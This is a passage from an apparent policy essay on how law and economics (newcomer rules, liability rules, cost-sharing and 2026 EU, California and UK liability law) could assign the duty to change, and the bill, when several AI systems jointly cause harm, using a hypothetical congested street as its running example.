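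The drawback is that a strict standard for new plants makes it more expensive to replace old ones. Suppose an old plant emits 100 tons of a pollutant a year, and a modern replacement would emit 60 tons even without special controls. The replacement would save its owner $10 million a year, so the owner would build it without regulation. If new plants have to cut emissions to 10 tons, at a cost of $12 million a year, the owner will keep running the old plant, which will go on emitting 100 tons a year.

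Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) studied US electric utilities and found that the stricter rules for new plants raised the average age of generating equipment by about three years. They found no statistically significant effect on emissions, so the outcome in the example is possible but not inevitable.

Old plants remained a large part of the problem. GAO calculated in 2012 that generating units that started up in or before 1978 supplied 45% of the electricity from US fossil-fuel units in 2010 but emitted 75% of the sulphur dioxide. They emitted about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide as newer units for the same amount of electricity. They would have been dirtier under almost any law, but Nash and Revesz argue in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007) that the lighter treatment gave owners a reason to keep such plants running.

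An operator with a protected AI system would have a similar reason to put off replacing it. This is an argument for refusing to promise permanent protection, as the FCC did with old radio receivers.

### What counts as new

A newcomer rule should go by when each system entered the place where the harm occurs. A five-year-old system that starts using the street this week is a newcomer there, even if C's software is only a year old. But entry can be gradual. CUBIC's arrival could date from the 2008 paper, from its adoption in Linux, or from when it began carrying enough traffic to matter. An AI company that tries a system on 1% of its users before releasing it to the rest creates the same uncertainty.

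Updates make it harder to decide which system is the most recent. If only the original launch date counted, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering would have been protected as part of an older system, even though the update was new.

Suppose A has used the street for five years and C, the newest system, for two. A used to send 30 vehicles an hour, which made the total 95, but an update last month raised A's traffic to 50. C is the most recently deployed, but A is the better choice here because undoing its update would bring the total back under 100 without removing any system from the street.

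However, not every update should count as a new arrival. Suppose A is sending 50 vehicles and its operator develops a more efficient version that needs only 30. Installing it would end the harm. But if the update also made A count as the newer system in any future dispute, the operator might keep the old version, just as the owner in the power-plant example kept the old plant.

The Clean Air Act partly solves this problem by applying its standards for new plants to any existing plant whose owner makes a physical or operational change that increases its emissions. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to exempt equipment replacements that cost up to 20% of a unit's value, but a federal appeals court struck this down in 2006 because the law covered any physical change that raised emissions. For AI, too, the effect on outsiders is a better test than the size of the update, because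 a small edit to a system's instructions can change its behaviour a great deal and a complete rewrite may leave its traffic the same.

On the street, A could keep its incumbent status for the vehicles it already sends, while the city treated any additional vehicles as new. The city would need to measure additions from a fixed date. Otherwise, an operator that increased its traffic by one vehicle an hour each week could call every update trivial and still be sending 52 more vehicles an hour after a year. When a system's effect is harder to count, a regulator could repeat the harm test for each major version, much as researchers have done with BBR.

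A system can change without its operator changing anything. A's software might depend on a language model from another company, which updates the model without telling anyone. A rule based on launch dates would not account for that update, and a rule based on update dates could burden A's operator for a change it did not make. If the logs record which version of the model was running, the model provider may be the one that should reverse the update.

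### When the newcomer rule is worth its extra cost

On the original figures, making C leave would cost $60,000 a month, twice the $30,000 for moving A. The fix would still be worth making, but it would save society $40,000 a month instead of $70,000, wasting $360,000 over a year.

C could still be the right choice if the cost estimates leave out what A's and B's users have built around those systems. But C would be the cheapest to change only if the omitted costs exceeded $30,000 a month for A and $15,000 a month for B.

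A newcomer rule is easier to defend soon after launch. Suppose moving C in its first month would have cost $10,000 a month, and that figure rose by $10,000 for every month C stayed, as customers arranged their deliveries around it. C would have been cheaper to move than A for the first two months, and more expensive from the fourth. This argument works only if those customers could have made equally good arrangements without C. If C is expensive to move because it offers a better service than A, removing it early loses the same benefit sooner.

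The rule might also save the cost of an investigation. If that cost is $60,000, as in the capability example, relying on launch dates for a year makes sense only if they pick the wrong system less than one time in six, because choosing C wrongly would waste $360,000. If C and A can easily make a deal, the rule need not waste any money, because C can pay A to leave.

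## Assigning the duty to change and the bill

Most arguments for making C leave are better arguments for making C pay. C's operator could have foreseen the harm, but that doesn't make it cheaper for C to leave. A city could order A to leave and order C to cover A's cost of $30,000 a month. This would end the harm at half the cost of making C leave.

### Four rules for the street

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out the options in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). In their framework, a court decides which of the two sides holds the entitlement and whether to protect it with a property rule or a liability rule, which makes four possible rules in all. Under a property rule, the other side can get the entitlement only by paying a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, the other side can override it without the holder's consent by paying a price the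 court sets.

| Rule | Who holds the entitlement | Who sets the price | What it means on the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Households | Households | The operators must end the harm or get every household's consent |
| 2 | Households | Court | The operators must end the harm or pay $100,000 a month |
| 3 | Operators | Operators | The households must live with the traffic or buy a departure at whatever price an operator accepts |
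| 4 | Operators | Court | The households can make A leave by paying it $30,000 a month |

If bargaining were free, A would leave under all four rules. The operators would pay for this under Rules 1 and 2, and the households would pay under Rules 3 and 4.

When bargaining is difficult, each rule has a weakness. Rule 1 suits the street fairly well, because the operators can comply by moving A without asking the households. But if every fix cost more than $100,000 a month, the operators would do better to compensate the households and carry on, and any one of the 500 could block this by refusing the money. Rule 2 removes that veto, but the court has to estimate the households' loss. If the court estimated it at $25,000 a month, the operators would pay that and leave the traffic as it was, since moving A costs more.

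Rule 3 leaves the households to deal with hold-outs and free-riding. Under Rule 4, A can't hold out because the court sets its price, and the city could prevent free-riding by charging each household $60. But the court has to estimate the cost of moving each system. If it priced A's departure at $20,000, A would still leave, though its operator would lose $10,000 a month. Pricing C's departure at $20,000 would be worse, because the households would then choose C and the fix would actually cost $60,000. A court choosing between Rules 2 and 4 should therefore ask whether it can estimate the households' losses or the operators' costs more accurately.

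Calabresi and Melamed also discuss entitlements that nobody may sell. If the traffic were blocking ambulances, for example, the city might refuse to let the operators buy permission to continue.

### Making the party that gains pay

The Arizona Supreme Court reached a result very close to Rule 4 in the same year, independently of the paper. In *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development*, a cattle feedlot was operating outside Phoenix before the developer Del Webb started building Sun City, a retirement community, nearby. Both expanded until the flies and smell from the feedlot's 20,000 to 30,000 cattle made the closest lots hard to sell. The court ordered Spur, the feedlot's owner, to move or shut down, and ordered Webb to pay Spur's reasonable costs of doing so.

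The court ordered an end to the nuisance to protect the residents, who had not known what they were moving next to. It made Webb pay the bill because Webb had brought the residents there and could have foreseen the problem. The court added that if Webb had been the only one harmed, it would have had good reason to refuse the order.

Like Webb, C's operator arrived later, could have foreseen the problem, and gains if somebody else moves. But Webb was complaining about the nuisance, whereas C's own vehicles are part of it.

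Nextel's case is closer in that respect. The company had built a national mobile phone network on licences originally used for dispatch radio, and its channels around 800 MHz were mixed in with those of police and fire departments. Emergency workers' radios could fail near Nextel's transmitters even when everyone followed the rules. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission ordered that the two kinds of service be moved to separate parts of the band. Thousands of public safety agencies and other users had to retune or replace equipment, and Nextel had to pay for it.

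In return, the commission gave Nextel new frequencies near 1.9 GHz, which the commission valued at $4.8 billion. Nextel could subtract its spending on the moves and the value of the frequencies it gave up from that amount, and would owe the Treasury any remainder. Police departments therefore did not have to pay for a change that mainly made room for a phone company.

The commission planned for the work to take three years, but the programme didn't end until 2021, partly because of negotiations with Mexico over frequencies near the border. Reimbursing agencies for whatever they reasonably spent gave them little reason to spend less, so somebody had to review thousands of claims. The fixed rebates for aircraft altimeters avoid that review, though some owners will receive more than they spend and others less.

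### Four ways to divide $30,000

If the operators have to pay for the fix, a court or regulator could divide A's monthly cost in at least four ways.

| Division | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the system that changes | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| By traffic | $13,043 | $11,739 | $5,217 |
| Equally | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| All on the newcomer | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |

Leaving the whole cost with A is simplest, since nobody has to calculate or collect a payment. But it rewards A's operator for making its system hard to change, as in the earlier example, where a rigid design costing $5,000 a month shifted the duty to B. With an equal split, that design would lose A's operator money. B would leave at a cost of $45,000, and A's operator would owe a third of that, or $15,000. Including the $5,000 for the design, it would pay $20,000 a month instead of $10,000.

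Dividing the bill by traffic gives every operator some reason to send fewer vehicles. Before the order, one more vehicle an hour would have raised B's share by about $157 a month. But this incentive doesn't match the harm, which appears when the total passes 100, so the hundred-and-first vehicle does far more damage than the fiftieth. The city would also have to base the shares on traffic before A left. If it used current traffic, A would pay nothing, B would owe $20,769 and C would owe $9,231.

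The equal split has a basis in game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 that a party's fair share of a joint result is the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could have arrived. A, B and C could have arrived in six orders. In each one, the first two systems add no harm and the last adds all of it. Each system is last in two of the six, so each is responsible for a third of the harm, and the city could divide the bill the same way.

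These shares are equal only because all three systems are needed to cause the harm. If the street could handle only 94 vehicles an hour, A and B would exceed the limit by themselves, and adding C would never change whether the limit was exceeded. Shapley's method would then charge A and B $15,000 each and C nothing, even though C is still the newest and adds 20 vehicles.

An equal split gives A a reason to overstate its cost, because A could gain $2,000 from the other two for every $3,000 it added. It could also attract companies that launch on a full street just to be paid to leave. If the street were worth only $20,000 a month to C, C would be the cheapest system to move, and A and B would each owe it $6,667 a month for going.

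Charging the newcomer prevents this, because C would bear the cost of its own departure. It also gives C's operator the right incentive before launch. If C's arrival forces somebody to spend $30,000 a month, the operator should launch C only if the street is worth more than that to C, and it is worth $60,000. But A's operator would have no reason to keep its own costs down, and neither incumbent's operator would have a reason to leave room for anyone else. The charge also depends only on the actual order of arrival, whereas Shapley's method gives all six possible orders equal weight.

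On the original street, there is a good case for charging C, since its operator could easily have counted the vehicles. The payment should be a standard amount so that A can't inflate it. If the newcomer could not have seen that the street was nearly full, equal shares are easier to defend, provided they exclude anyone who launched only to collect a payment.

### Compensation for harm already done

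The households may also have a claim for what they lost before the fix, which would be $400,000 if A left after four months. Under joint and several liability, they could collect all of it from any liable operator, most likely A's, which is the richest. A's operator could then seek contribution from the other two, or $133,333 each if the shares are equal. If C's operator had gone bankrupt, the operators of A and B would have to cover its share. Under proportionate liability, each operator owes only its own share, so the households would not recover the $133,333 owed by C's operator.

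*The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* explains that economists generally favour joint and several liability when one party is well placed to supervise the others, as a main contractor supervises subcontractors. Proportionate liability may be better when the parties, like A, B and C, act independently and can't control one another.

Proportionate liability would even pick out the right system on the street, without anyone comparing the operators' costs. With equal shares, each operator would owe $33,333 for every month of harm. A would leave, because leaving would cost only $30,000, while B and C would stay. Shares based on traffic would have the same result. But if leaving cost A $35,000, all three would stay and pay under equal shares, and society would miss a saving of $65,000 a month.

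Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, model this problem with two parties whose carelessness a court can detect only imperfectly. When both have been careless, the efficient charge for each is the harm that its own care would have prevented, given that the other was careless:

*L*ₐ = *H*ₐᵦ − *H*ᵦ

Here *H*ₐᵦ is the harm when both parties are careless and *H*ᵦ is the harm when only the second is. In the earlier two-operator example, the charge is $100 each, the same as under Cooter and Porat's rule, so splitting $100 between the operators produces too little care. Joint and several liability can do worse if only one operator has any money, because that operator expects to pay $100 and the other expects to pay nothing.

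The model gives the opposite result when either party's carelessness is enough to cause most of the harm. Splitting the loss then produces too much care, because each party pays for harm that its own care would not have prevented. The overall effect on care of moving away from joint and several liability therefore depends on which kinds of accident are common, and data are needed to determine that.

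#### Evidence from American reforms

Since the 1980s, many US states have limited joint and several liability, usually by making a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a minimum, often 50%. Carvell and colleagues compared accidental death rates across states before and after these reforms, from 1981 to 2004. They left out deaths from car accidents, which many other laws affect, and from drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. The remaining deaths included those from falls, drownings and fires.

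The reforms reduced these deaths by 2.8%, or by 3.4% after the researchers accounted for other changes to accident law. If every state adopted such a reform, the larger reduction would mean about 1,700 fewer deaths a year. The effect was concentrated among children up to five and people aged 65 or over, and was larger for reforms that had been in place for more than five years. Death rates did not change significantly in the two years before a reform, so it is less likely that they were already falling for some other reason.

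The researchers suggest that a wealthy defendant who no longer has to pay for everyone has more reason to bring the other careless parties into court, which gives those parties more reason to be careful. If that is right and households always sued A's operator, the operators of B and C might have too little reason to be careful.

*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) had found no significant effect from these reforms in similar data. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to treating overdoses separately and adjusting for each state's existing trend. The estimate therefore depends on how researchers set up the comparison. It also comes from accidents such as falls on badly kept stairs, so it is weak evidence about how companies would run AI systems.

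#### When nobody was careless

All three operators might have met every standard a court could reasonably apply. Lawyers use the term "residual loss" for the harm that remains when everyone has taken proper care. Victims bear this loss under a negligence rule, and injurers bear it under strict liability.

Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, ask when it is better to split this residual loss between injurer and victim. They distinguish care from activity. A motorist, for example, can drive more carefully or drive less. Courts can often check how carefully someone drove but rarely know how much driving is worthwhile. Whoever bears the residual loss has a reason to cut back on their activity, so who bears it affects how much of each activity takes place.

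The common objection that sharing a loss weakens everyone's reason to be careful has much less force if only careful parties get to share, because a careless one still risks paying for everything. Carbonara and colleagues find that sharing can help when the two sides are similarly able to reduce the risk, when the law has competing aims, or when risk is subadditive, meaning the combined risk is less than the sum of the separate risks. Sharing can also act as insurance for parties that would struggle to absorb a large loss alone.

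The street meets few of these conditions. Making the households bear part of the loss would give an incentive to people who can't reduce the traffic. The risk is also superadditive, since the systems do no harm separately and $100,000 of harm together. The case for sharing the loss among the three operators is stronger, because each can send fewer vehicles, but the model was not designed for that question.

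### Liability compared with a direct order

Liability has the advantage of letting the operators use what they know about their own costs, but it works only if somebody sues. Each household loses $2,400 a year, which is probably less than a lawyer would charge to investigate three route-planning systems, so the households would need to sue as a group. By the time they won, they might have lost several times what the fix would have cost. An operator with no money would also have little to fear from a lawsuit.

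A regulator can act sooner. It can see the combined traffic, so before launch it could have limited C to five vehicles an hour. But it has to know enough about costs to choose well, and it needs authority over every operator involved.

A city can combine these approaches by ordering a change for the future and leaving compensation for past losses to the courts. The city would have to make clear that B and C are not liable for traffic the order allows. Otherwise, they might leave as well, and the fix would cost $135,000 a month.

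### The law at the end of 2026

The newest laws on AI harms are mainly about who owes compensation. They do little to settle which of several systems has to change.

#### The European Union

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to apply to earlier products. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable, and a company that pays can seek recovery from the others under national law. A company can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage.

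When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects on it of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including through interconnection. This rule should help someone harmed by an AI agent that behaved badly after receiving a foreseeable kind of message from another agent. It is less clear that the rule would help in the street example, because the systems of A, B and C share a road but nobody uses them together in the ordinary sense, and each might be as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

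A bigger problem for the households is that the directive compensates people only for death, injury, property damage and data loss, and for the losses that follow from these. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a resident whose health suffered might have a claim. Noise, delay and a lower house price would not be enough. A business that lost money because of interacting AI systems could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can.

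The directive makes it easier for people with a valid claim to prove it. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that it is likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions.

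Companies also remain liable for defects caused by software updates they control, or by failing to supply an update needed for safety. Having launched a system earlier therefore doesn't protect a company from liability for later changes to it. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service can be liable as its manufacturer.

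#### California

The California Legislature's *AB 316* took effect in January 2026. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The new section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

A's operator therefore couldn't avoid liability by saying that its software chose the street without instructions. It could still argue that the traffic would have been harmless without B and C, or that it could not have foreseen C's arrival. The section doesn't cover how to divide the loss, so a court would apply California's general rules. Under those rules, liable defendants are jointly responsible for economic losses, but each owes only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering.

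#### England and Wales

In August 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued its final legal statement on AI, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the statement is not binding but will probably influence the courts.

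One of the taskforce's examples, described in *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026), is very close to an interaction harm. Two waste plants, only one of which uses AI, negligently release equal amounts of waste into a river and together push pollution past a threshold. The taskforce suggests that a court could apply the principle of material contribution to damage. Mishcon de Reya explains that this principle covers cases in which several parties breached a duty of care and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it.

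The same reasoning should apply if AI runs both plants. It would also cover the busier street, where no single departure would have ended the harm. But the principle requires a breach of duty, and an operator that sent a reasonable number of vehicles with no way of knowing about the others may not have breached one. If it did breach a duty and paid the households, it could seek contribution from the other liable operators under a 1978 statute.

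### Logs at every handoff, and a presumption

These laws are harder to apply when agents give work to one another. An orchestrating agent divides a request into tasks and passes them to other agents, which often belong to different companies. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points out that the orchestrating agent may choose them while it is working, so no person ever approved the combination. A manufacturer, by contrast, knows which parts it used in its product.

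Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity linked to its developer. Without one, a victim might learn from a complete log which agent made a mistake and still have nobody to sue. Developers have already published technical standards that could support much of this, but the law doesn't generally require companies to use them this way.

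Legislators would also have to decide who pays. One option Srinivasan offers is a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility. The victim would start with a single identifiable defendant, and the developer could rebut the presumption by proving that the fault lay elsewhere. This would give developers a reason to keep good logs, because the presumption would be hard to rebut without them. The economic argument about supervision also gives the presumption some support, since an orchestrating agent chooses the other agents and can check their work.

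But the presumption could easily fall on the wrong party. The company that deploys the agent may have chosen which partners the agent can use, and the cheapest fix may be to change one of those partners. Developers might also respond by limiting their agents to working with agents from the same company, which would make responsibility clearer but reduce competition.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, raise a related objection to strict liability for whoever is responsible for an orchestrating agent. They warn that if companies cannot practically manage or insure the risk, such liability will discourage them from using agents. They propose registering each agent to a legal person and checking its actions against machine-readable legal rules as it works. They designed the system they recommend, so their claim that something like it is necessary deserves some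 caution. But their point about insurance is sound, because an insurer needs to know which agents a policy covers and what they are authorised to do.

Handoff logs can expose trade secrets and customers' private information, so courts would need powers to keep them confidential, as the European Union's directive provides. Even a complete log may not be enough to identify which message caused the harm, since that can require replaying the episode.

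More fundamentally, neither proposal would help much on the street, because A, B and C affect one another only by filling the same road. There is no handoff to log and no orchestrating agent to blame. The equivalent of logging handoffs would be a duty to report hourly vehicle counts to the city. A general rule on logging should therefore cover a system's effects on shared resources as well as its messages to other agents.

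### What an order should contain

An order should state the required behaviour and let the operator choose the method. "A must keep its vehicles off this street" is better than "A must retrain its model", because A's operator may know a cheaper way to keep them off. The order also has to cap B's and C's traffic so that they don't fill the space A leaves.

The order should then require a test of all the systems running together. A test of A alone would show that its vehicles had left the street, but not whether they had overloaded the next one or whether B and C had changed their routes once the street was quieter. The operators should repeat the test after any update that could affect traffic. The order should also name someone with access to all three sets of counts to check the results.

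The order should set out the payment in as much detail as the change. If C is to pay A $30,000 a month, it should specify when payments start, what happens if C itself leaves or goes bankrupt, and whether the amount is fixed or depends on receipts. Payments should stop if A's vehicles return. C should pay upfront for any engineering or provide a guarantee, so that A doesn't depend on a competitor staying in business.

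The order needs a review date because costs change. In the earlier breakdown, more frequent model updates made A $5,000 a month more expensive to move than B. A review after six months, when A's first round of engineering runs out, would catch such a change before anyone pays for another round. The city should hold the review earlier if a new system starts operating on the street or the total approaches 100.

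A review should not reopen everything, because moving the duty from A to B would create new costs for both, and a difference of $5,000 a month might not cover them. The city should also ask why A's cost rose. If A's operator made its system more rigid, hoping to pass the duty to B, the city could keep A off the street and leave the payment at $30,000.
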